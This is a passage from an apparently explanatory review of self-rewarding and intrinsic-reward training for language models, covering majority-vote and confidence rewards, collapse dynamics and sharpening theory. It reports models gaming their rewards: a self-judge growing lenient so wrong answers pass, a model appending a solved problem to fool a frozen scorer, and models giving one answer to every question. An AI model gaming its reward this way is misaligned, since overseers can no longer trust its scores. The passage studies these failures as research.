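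The explanation that CREAM succeeds by learning mainly from reliable preferences is also incomplete. It can't explain the first round, when C averaged only 0.39, which gave the swapped pairs more weight than the original ones, and accuracy still rose by 1.5 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model judge individual steps of a maths solution. They had found that GPT-4o agreed with people 88 percent of the time when comparing two steps, but only 32 percent when scoring whole solutions. At each point in a solution, the model proposed six possible next steps and compared them. The best and worst formed a DPO pair, and the solution continued from the best.

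Over three rounds, the 72-billion-parameter model that graded its answers step by step raised its average on six maths tests from 55.9 to 60.6 percent. A version that graded whole answers rose from 57.1 to 58.7, then fell to 58.5 and 55.8. These averages weight each test equally, though the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems and the 2023 AMC set only 40. About four-fifths of the step-by-step model's gain comes from solving eight more of these 70 problems, and the other version's drop in the last round comes from solving six fewer. The 7-billion-parameter model's 3.8-point gain on the much larger MATH test is better evidence of improvement.

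The judge in this loop learned its skill from outside sources. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a grader on PRM800K, a large set of human ratings of solution steps, and used the grader to select examples. OpenAI's o1 then wrote the explanations that taught the model to judge. During self-rewarding, the judge's accuracy barely changed, falling from 92.8 to 92.2 percent in the smaller model and staying at 95.6 percent in the larger.

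### Wrong answers that pass more often

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) compared a model's verdicts on its own answers with their actual correctness during training. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers without seeing the answer key, and was trained with DPO on the accepted and rejected ones. Zhou had the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Five rounds of training produced the same pattern. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

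The wrong answers had become more convincing to other models too. Judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent after. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, so this was not another case of judges rewarding length.

How far acceptance can exceed accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. As before, let a be the model's accuracy, and suppose the judge accepts a share t of right answers and s of wrong ones. Acceptance then exceeds accuracy by

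(1 − a)s − a(1 − t),

which can't be more than 1 − a. At 20 percent accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. When the model could write out its reasoning, accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap only 8.6 to 12.5 points. The extreme result therefore applies to problems that a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has most to learn.

Zhou greatly reduced the problem by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it was grading. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9 to 1.2 percent, and using this judge for training prevented the inflation. But the conditions were favourable, because the judge could itself solve about 93 percent of the problems that the model in training got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem has no correct answer of its own to compare with.

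## Can agreement or confidence replace a grader?

A loop can also calculate its reward from the model's answers or probabilities instead of written verdicts. These intrinsic rewards measure either agreement among the model's samples or the model's confidence. In 2025 both kinds raised maths scores about as much as training with an answer key did. In most longer runs on large sets of problems, accuracy later fell while the reward stayed high.

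The best-known agreement reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model sample many answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. The reward for an answer y is

r(y) = 1 if y matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.

A common confidence reward uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For an answer of T tokens,

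r(y) = −(1/T) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T), where H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v).

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and the sum runs over all tokens. If only two tokens are possible, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the more lopsided split gets a higher reward. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all tokens. Unlike voting, confidence rewards also work on code and prose.

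### One update on eight samples

Suppose a model answers the oranges problem eight times, giving the correct 6 five times, 16 twice and 12 once. The majority vote picks 6, so each 6 gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0, just as they would with an answer key. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Rescaling the rewards within the group, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, gives each 6 an advantage of 0.77 and each other answer an advantage of −1.29.

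Now suppose the correct answer is 6, and the model gives 16 five times, 6 twice and 12 once. The vote picks 16, so each 16 has an advantage of 0.77 and each 6 has −1.29. With an answer key, each 6 would have had 1.73 and every other answer −0.58. Training on the vote therefore makes 6 less likely, and the next vote is even more likely to pick 16. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that on complex tasks the correct answer is often not the most frequent one.

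When a majority vote decides which answers to reward, wrong answers do less damage if they are scattered. If the model gives 16 twice and six other wrong answers once each, the vote wrongly rewards two samples but rightly rejects six. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that the vote was initially right on only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. The 92 percent figure makes the method look better than it is, because the model's accuracy was only about 13 percent. A rule that rejected every answer would have been right about 87 percent of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

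### The first successes

Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, treating each benchmark separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a model already trained for reasoning, improved from 51.7 to 69.2 percent on AIME. Mistral-Nemo, which started below 1 percent on that test, did not improve.

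A single answer from the trained model was also more accurate on average than a vote among the original model's answers, by more than 20 points in one test. TTRL can exceed the original vote's accuracy because it takes a new vote at every step, and what the model learns from one question can change its answers to others.

Part of the gain probably came from tidier answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a usual limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2 percent on the easiest problems and 39.2 percent on the hardest.

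In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared Intuitor with two alternatives, one that based rewards on an answer key and one that based them on votes. The table gives percent accuracy. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting what a program will output.

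| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

As a reward, self-certainty did slightly worse than the answer key in maths but better in programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because self-certainty covers all of the model's working, while the other two rewards depend only on the final answer.

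Here too, some of the improvement came from following the format. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2 percent on GSM8K. Training raised its score to 71.1 percent. It can hardly have learned grade-school maths from its own confidence, so most of that gain must have come from learning to respond properly to the prompt.

Confidence rewards also proved easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, and accuracy collapsed around step 100. Scoring with the model in training instead of the frozen copy prevented this in their runs.

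Direct attempts to lower entropy soon showed problems. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports useful gains within 10 training steps but adds that lowering entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers by meaning and rewards those in larger groups. It warns that a model could exploit this by becoming confident in a common wrong answer, and filters out questions with very high or very low entropy.

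### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each set. For 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, the peak matched that of training with true answers.

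On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about three-quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If a model answers 1 to every question, its answers always agree, so it earns the full reward without solving any problems.

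Early stopping avoids the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that a validation set of 1 percent of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to identify when performance peaked. This adds an external checker, but only to decide when to stop.

Another remedy is to take the starting model's votes on each problem once and keep the winning answers as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. Freezing the labels worked here, although freezing the scorer failed in Intuitor. The likely reason is that the model can get a higher score from a frozen scorer by changing the text it rates, whereas the model cannot change the fixed labels.

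Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They could select these problems without true answers, using the share of samples that agreed with the majority vote. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and became comparable to that from training on the whole set with true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can overrule the vote when a popular answer is wrong, but the loop is then no longer closed.

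### Five rewards and many settings

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (March 2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, using either majority votes or true answers to determine the reward, and measured its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 AMC. Early in training, the model trained on majority votes was at least as accurate as the one trained on true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

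He and colleagues then varied four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards: the randomness of sampling, the size of each update batch, the number of samples per problem, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With voting, training was most stable when each update used the full batch of 64 problems, and it collapsed within 20 steps when each update used only one. The drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Training collapsed sooner with more samples per problem, even though more samples should make the vote more reliable. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. They suggest that a clearer majority pushes the model harder towards the voted answer, whether or not it is right. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or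 roughly four passes.

The rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns more | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from equal | Slow decline, or little change |
| Probability of the whole answer | High product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
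| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003. Averaging the probabilities instead removes this penalty, but the model can then raise its average by repeating predictable text.

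He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, which slightly overstates their results. They report that nearly all settings degraded, but self-certainty stayed stable with every number of samples they tried, although it barely improved accuracy.

To see how the reward affected the model, they also trained it separately on each of 25 MATH problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This is consistent with their proof that, under certain assumptions, majority-vote training concentrates probability on the initial majority answer.

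### Using collapse as a forecast

Some models lasted much longer than others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, kept more than 80 percent of its vote-based rewards correct throughout training. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figure was near zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Larger models sometimes collapsed sooner than smaller ones in the same family, as when Qwen3-4B became unstable well before Qwen3-1.7B.

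He and colleagues therefore propose choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers based on how many steps they take to collapse. They define the collapse step as the first step at which under 1 percent of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with true answers, and the collapse step predicted that gain better than pass@k did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. These runs needed 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training of all seven.

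Seven models is a small sample for testing a predictor. The paper also says the method needs no true answers, but it defines a correct reward as one that matches the reward from the true answer. A developer without an answer key would therefore need some other sign of collapse.

### Self-judging on an easy-to-check task

The rewards above are computed without checking an answer's content. A study by He and colleagues compared one of them with written self-judgment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are much easier to check than to find. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted to check whether the expression was valid, used each number exactly once and reached the target.

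Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 4,000 puzzles, both reached higher accuracy with self-judging than with trajectory-level entropy. The share of correct verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judge, but then recovered and stayed above half. Accuracy rose throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model improved from just over 60 percent to over 80 percent.

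The paper classes this reward as external because the rules of arithmetic determine whether each answer is correct, but the model applied those rules itself. A model also judged its own answers in Zhou's experiment, where it came to accept nearly all its wrong answers to word problems. The likely difference is that Countdown gives the judge explicit rules it can follow without solving the puzzle. Even so, the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. He and colleagues did not report majority voting on this task, so the comparison is only with a reward that had failed quickly elsewhere.

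### Why small sets are safer

Training on fewer problems prevented collapse more reliably than any change of settings. He et al. ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

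A harsher test used 32 problems on which the model's vote was wrong and more than 40 percent of the samples agreed with it. The votes used in training soon became wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and the AMC still improved. Correct votes can't explain this improvement. Training may instead have improved the format of the model's answers or made it commit to an answer more readily. Early gains from voting are therefore poor evidence that the model learned any maths from the votes.

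Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of set size by the way problems influence one another. In a simplified model from October 2026, each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference on a problem depends partly on a parameter for that problem alone and partly on a parameter that all the problems share. In a language model the shared part could be a habit such as preferring short answers or a particular number. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem is

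F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of answering plus. The push favours whichever answer is ahead, and it is strongest when that answer has a probability of about 79 percent.

A bias shared across problems grows when the model is undecided on them but shrinks when it is confident. Suppose p is 60 percent on one problem and 40 percent on another. Their pushes on the shared parameter are both 0.048 but in opposite directions, so they cancel. If random variation in the samples then raises p to 65 and 45 percent, the pushes become 0.068 towards plus and 0.025 towards minus, so the shared parameter moves further towards plus and raises p on both problems. If p had started at 90 and 10 percent, a similar nudge would raise it to about 92 and 12 percent. The pushes would then be 0.062 towards plus and 0.080 towards minus, which would move the shared parameter back.

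More problems give the bias more time to grow. Each problem gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to become confident, while the shared parameter still receives a push from all of them. Ding estimates the number of problems above which the model collapses as

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F_max/F_start)).

Here δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, F_max is the strongest possible push (0.096), and F_start is the push at the model's starting confidence. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter of its value. In one set of simulations, the model initially gave its leading answer a probability of 62 percent, and the threshold was 536 problems. Above that threshold, the reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Models that started with confidence above 79 percent never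 collapsed.

This account also fits Shafayat and colleagues' success with easy problems, on which the model already has a clear preference. It fits the effect of sample size less well. In Ding's simulations, more samples per problem raised the threshold, whereas in He and colleagues' experiments they made collapse happen sooner.

Ding also trained a small neural network to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version designed so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back restored the collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, the best forecast of which runs would collapse, based on the initial network, was right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one condition that looked safe from the start, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Rewarding the network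 for a balanced mix of answers stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers settled into another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding has not yet tested the theory on a pretrained language model.

### When the model also writes the problems

Majority voting still needs a supply of questions. In R-Zero, one of several methods that He and colleagues review, one model writes problems and another solves them, and a majority vote replaces the answer key. The model that writes problems gets the most reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50 percent, and it loses reward for repeating itself. SQLM also rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

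Such problems are useful for training because the solver's samples disagree and can be compared. But that disagreement also makes the vote less trustworthy, and there is no answer key to check it against. As the solver improves, the problem-writer has to find harder problems to keep the solver at 50 percent, so there is no reason to expect the voted answers to become more reliable.

R-Zero targets problems with 50 percent agreement among samples, which is nearly the opposite of Shafayat and colleagues' remedy of keeping the problems with the most agreement. In Ding's model, 50 percent is also well inside the range where a shared bias grows, and a loop that keeps producing new problems loses the protection of a small problem set. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they were not measured on R-Zero itself. Methods that run code to determine the answers to self-written problems don't depend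 on votes.

### Training on the questions at hand

Test-time training on a small set is the most promising use of these rewards. It suits a fixed batch of questions without known answers, when a program can compare the final answers and the model's majority vote is usually right. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on 40 AMC problems. Its accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once the samples for each problem agreed, the reward did little to change the model further.

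Test-time training should be compared with taking a vote, which needs no training. Shafayat and colleagues found that test-time training improved the accuracy of a 32-sample vote only modestly, with larger gains on larger test sets. Zuo and colleagues reported bigger improvements, and the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's votes on every benchmark they compared. If that holds, the main practical benefit is that a developer can generate many samples during training and only one per question afterwards. For questions that need answering only once, a vote may do nearly as well with less computation.

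*Learning on the Job* (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B on tasks selected from an existing collection for their relevance to the test, then continued with test-time training on the test questions, using majority votes. The combination gave the best results on all of the paper's maths benchmarks, so training on the test questions helped even after training on similar ones.

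## Why do these loops stop improving?

Models trained with self-rewarding or majority voting tend to improve quickly, then level off and sometimes decline. Simple arithmetic can explain all three stages, even if the judge never gets worse.

Take a single problem that the model answers correctly with probability a. A judge accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate s, and the model trains on the accepted answers. If the trained model reproduces exactly the accepted mix, its new accuracy is at / (at + (1 − a)s), as in the filtering example earlier. The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

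new odds = old odds × t/s.

Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers (t) and 40 percent of wrong ones (s), so t/s is 2. A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy then rises to 67, 80 and 89 percent over three rounds. If the judge instead accepts wrong answers twice as often as right ones, accuracy falls to 33, 20 and 11 percent. With enough rounds, accuracy on a problem approaches 100 percent if t is greater than s, and zero if s is greater than t.

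Real problem sets usually include some of each. Suppose a model starts at 50 percent on each of 100 problems, and the ratio is 2 on 70 of them and 1/2 on the other 30.

| Round | Accuracy on the 70 | Accuracy on the 30 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 65.6 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 3.0 | 68.8 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 70 |

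The model's accuracy is limited to 70 percent because the judge favours the right answer on 70 percent of the problems. If the judge favoured the right answer more strongly on those problems, the model would reach the limit sooner but would not exceed it.

Different starting points are enough to produce a decline. Suppose the ratio is 4 on the 70 problems, which still start at 50 percent, and 1/2 on the other 30, which start at 90 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 62 percent to 80.5 and then 86.7, before falling to 84.8, 80.5 and 76.5 as it approaches 70. Accuracy rises at first because the judge is more decisive on the 70 problems, and the model's high starting accuracy on the other 30 takes several rounds to disappear.

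With a perfect checker, which never accepts a wrong answer, one round takes the model to 100 percent on every problem where it sampled at least one right answer. An imperfect checker leads to the same limit over more rounds if, on every problem, it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Neither checker helps on problems where the model never samples a right answer, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of those two probabilities, and zero odds stay zero.

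### When the assumptions fail

This model assumes that training copies the accepted mix exactly, that the acceptance rates t and s stay fixed, and that training on one problem does not affect another. In the oranges problem, the rates changed. The judge first accepted every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so the ratio was 2. After training, the only wrong answer left was 16, which the judge always accepts, so the ratio fell to 1 and accuracy stayed at 57 percent. A loop can stall on a problem even when the judge initially favours the right answer.

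Training on one problem can also change a model's answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of six maths problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, its answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right. Ding's shared bias is a harmful effect of the same kind.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for reinforcement learning with rewards rescaled within each group of answers, as in DeepSeek-R1. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, their equation for its rate of change is

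dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

In this equation, t is training time, η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. As in the odds model, errors shrink if J is positive and grow if it is negative. As long as J stays positive, a noisier checker slows learning but does not change the final result. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

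The reassuring part of this result holds only if J is positive for each problem, not just on average. In the 100-problem example, the loop could still lose 30 problems even if the judge accepted 68 percent of right answers and 52 percent of wrong ones overall, for an average J of 0.16. Artificial noise spreads errors across problems, whereas a model that misreads a question may misjudge its answers the same way every time.

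*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked the prediction on naturally occurring errors, where a wrong program passes its tests. During training, the share of such programs drifted down in one of three model families, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long. The odds model may explain the flat shares. A wrong program that passes every test earns the same reward as a correct one, so its ratio is 1, and selection neither spreads nor removes it.

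### What the sharpening theorems prove

The odds model takes the judge's accuracy as given. Theories of sharpening cover the case where the judge is just the language model's own probabilities. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls a model sharpened if, on nearly every question, it gives most of its probability to the answer the original model rated most probable.

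A model's most probable answer can be hard to find. Suppose its first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full answer has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.95, so that full answer has probability 0.38. Always taking the most likely next token leads to A and misses the 0.38 answer. Finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable in the worst case, though calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang, Block and colleagues see this difference in difficulty as one source of "hidden knowledge" that self-training can bring out.

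They prove both a limit and a guarantee. The limit depends on

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the most probable answer).

For some families of models, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. C can easily reach tens of thousands, because even the most probable long answer has a tiny probability. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples is guaranteed to produce a sharpened model with close to the minimum number of samples, if the model can represent the distribution of those selected answers. A reinforcement-learning version can avoid the dependence on C by exploring, but it needs a clear margin between the most probable answer and the next.

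None of this proves that the most probable answer is correct, so Huang, Block and colleagues tested it experimentally. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples, and accuracy sometimes fell with more, either because the model was weak or because the rule favoured short answers with too little reasoning. Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19 percent on MATH and 2 percent on GSM8K, relative to always taking the most likely next token. These figures somewhat overstate the typical benefit, because the researchers chose promising combinations and reported the best point in training. Nearly every question had a correct answer among the 50 samples, so a better method of choosing between them could have raised accuracy further.

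Repeating such a loop concentrates probability on the answer the model already favours. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability, and a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves, the ideal update raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is 1, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. If the imagined model's answers to the oranges problem are four complete texts with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, one update changes these to 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent. A second gives 72, 23, 5 and 0.3 percent, and after a third the leading answer has 91 percent. The order never changes, so if the leading answer is wrong, repeated updates drive the chance of a right answer towards zero.

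Majority voting behaves similarly, except that the probabilities of all texts with the same final answer rise together. He et al. show that an ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). When β is 1, a majority answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent over three updates. They prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, and that the total probability of the other answers shrinks by a constant factor each round, provided that the majority never changes and every update makes the majority answer more likely.

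Strictly, those assumptions are too weak to guarantee the conclusion. A probability that goes from 50 to 60, 65 and 67.5 percent, with each gain half the previous one, rises every round but never passes 70. The conclusion holds if every update reaches its ideal, or at least covers a fixed share of the distance to it. The theorem is best read as describing where the reward pushes the model.

### Does repetition rescue a weak start?

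Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, are more optimistic. Their theory covers a loop that updates its own reward each round, whereas Huang, Block and colleagues analysed sharpening towards a fixed starting model. They first prove that a single update can fail when the starting model spreads its probability thinly. For the hardest cases, the failure rate is at least roughly

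√(κ₀ log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is C for the starting model, |Π| is the number of models that training could produce, and n is the number of training examples. They then bound the failure rate after T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its own top answer on any question, and γ measures that answer's lead over the next most likely one. Failure means the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start. They also note that this decay matches the usual pattern of early gains followed by a plateau.

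The proof usefully covers the whole loop, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. It uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, not the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used. It also bounds confidence rather than correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every question with 99.9 percent probability would pass the test for δ = 0.01.

The bound also does not show that repetition overcomes a poor start, though repetition may well help weak models in practice. The definition of c includes the starting model, so 1/c is at least as large as κ₀. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and repetition can improve the bound by a factor of two at most. A weak start still worsens the bound through c, however many rounds follow.

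### Fitting a curve to the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to describe the whole course of training with two equations. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same quantity for the answers the model selects from several samples. Lower values count as better. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

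dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b.

The solver improves faster than the verifier (α is greater than β), so the gap shrinks and takes the driving force with it. Both uncertainties therefore approach a limit exponentially:

U_s(t) ≈ A × e^(−k(α−β)t) + U_s(∞),

where A is the total improvement. As an invented example, let U_s start at 10 and U_v at 6, with α = 3, β = 1, k = 0.1 and b = 0. Both approach 4, and the solver has covered 86 percent of the distance after ten rounds. The limit is lower than the verifier's starting value because the verifier improves too.

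The curves explained over 90 percent of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty across ten rounds, on two maths datasets and with two ways of judging. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent on MATH and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of one-billion-parameter models, a model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than one near the start of its training.

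A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that slow down look exponential over ten points. The selection rule also produces part of the gap. It discards answers with low grades and then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token, so the selected answers would usually have lower uncertainty even if the grades were meaningless.

The equations also make the odd prediction that a model that starts out worse at solving ends up better, because the larger gap makes the verifier improve more. If the solver in the example starts at 12 instead of 10, with the same verifier, the final uncertainty is 3 instead of 4. Because the curves can only approach their limit, they cannot describe runs in which performance peaks and then falls. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning that they chose the equations to fit observed behaviour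 rather than deriving them from how training works. Within these limitations, the equations could help a developer estimate from the first few rounds how much more training is worth paying for.

Sun and colleagues also used the equations to predict the effect of outside help, in this case a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3. They predicted that the total number of answers would matter but the timing would not. Final accuracy differed by only 0.5 to 2.2 points depending on whether the answers were added early, late or evenly. The answers raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH by 3.4 points on average but slightly lowered its score on GSM8K, where the model was already close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy.

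### Training on copies

The loops so far all select among the model's answers. If a model trains on its own output without any selection, the ideal result is the same model. The average training loss for a successor R that learns from samples of a model Q is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which the successor can't change, and D measures how far R is from Q. The loss is lowest when R equals Q. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, conclude that pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement.

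With a limited number of samples, copying also loses variety. Let V be the chance that two answers drawn from the model differ. For the oranges problem, counting the last 10 percent as one answer, V is 0.70. Now draw N answers and let the next model reproduce their frequencies exactly. Two draws from the new model come from the same stored answer with probability 1/N, and then they must match. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old model. On average, therefore,

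new V = (1 − 1/N) × old V.

V falls from 0.70 to about 0.24 in ten rounds with ten samples per round, but only to 0.69 with a thousand. Eventually, only one answer remains. Since the sampling favours no answer, the probability that the remaining answer is 6 equals its initial share, 40 percent. Average accuracy doesn't change, but pass@10 falls from over 99 percent to 40 percent.

The paper's subtitle, "Self-improvement and Singularity Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", claims much more than its resampling result. Zenil and colleagues call that result "intentionally narrow" because it describes copying without selection, not neural network training in general. They accept that a system can improve using data it generates itself if a proof checker, a program test or the rules of a game determine what counts as success. Their term "symbolic model synthesis" covers any system, including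 a neural network, that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or rules, and they describe Fable and Astra as already moving in that direction. The theorem is therefore not evidence against loops of that kind.

The paper's calculation on outside data is also less pessimistic than its title. If each round mixes in some data from the true distribution, the error shrinks toward zero as long as the shares of real data add up without limit, even if the shares themselves approach zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of the original. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the error never falls below half the original.

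### Model collapse and what prevents it

Researchers use "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when models train repeatedly on generated data, especially the loss of rare kinds of output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) applies the term whenever a model trained on generated data is worse than the original model that produced the data. In one of its controlled tests, this happened even with 10 million generated examples, 50 times as many as the original model had trained on. Selecting which generated examples to train on reversed the result. On a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1, the new model overtook the original when selection scored about 0.6.

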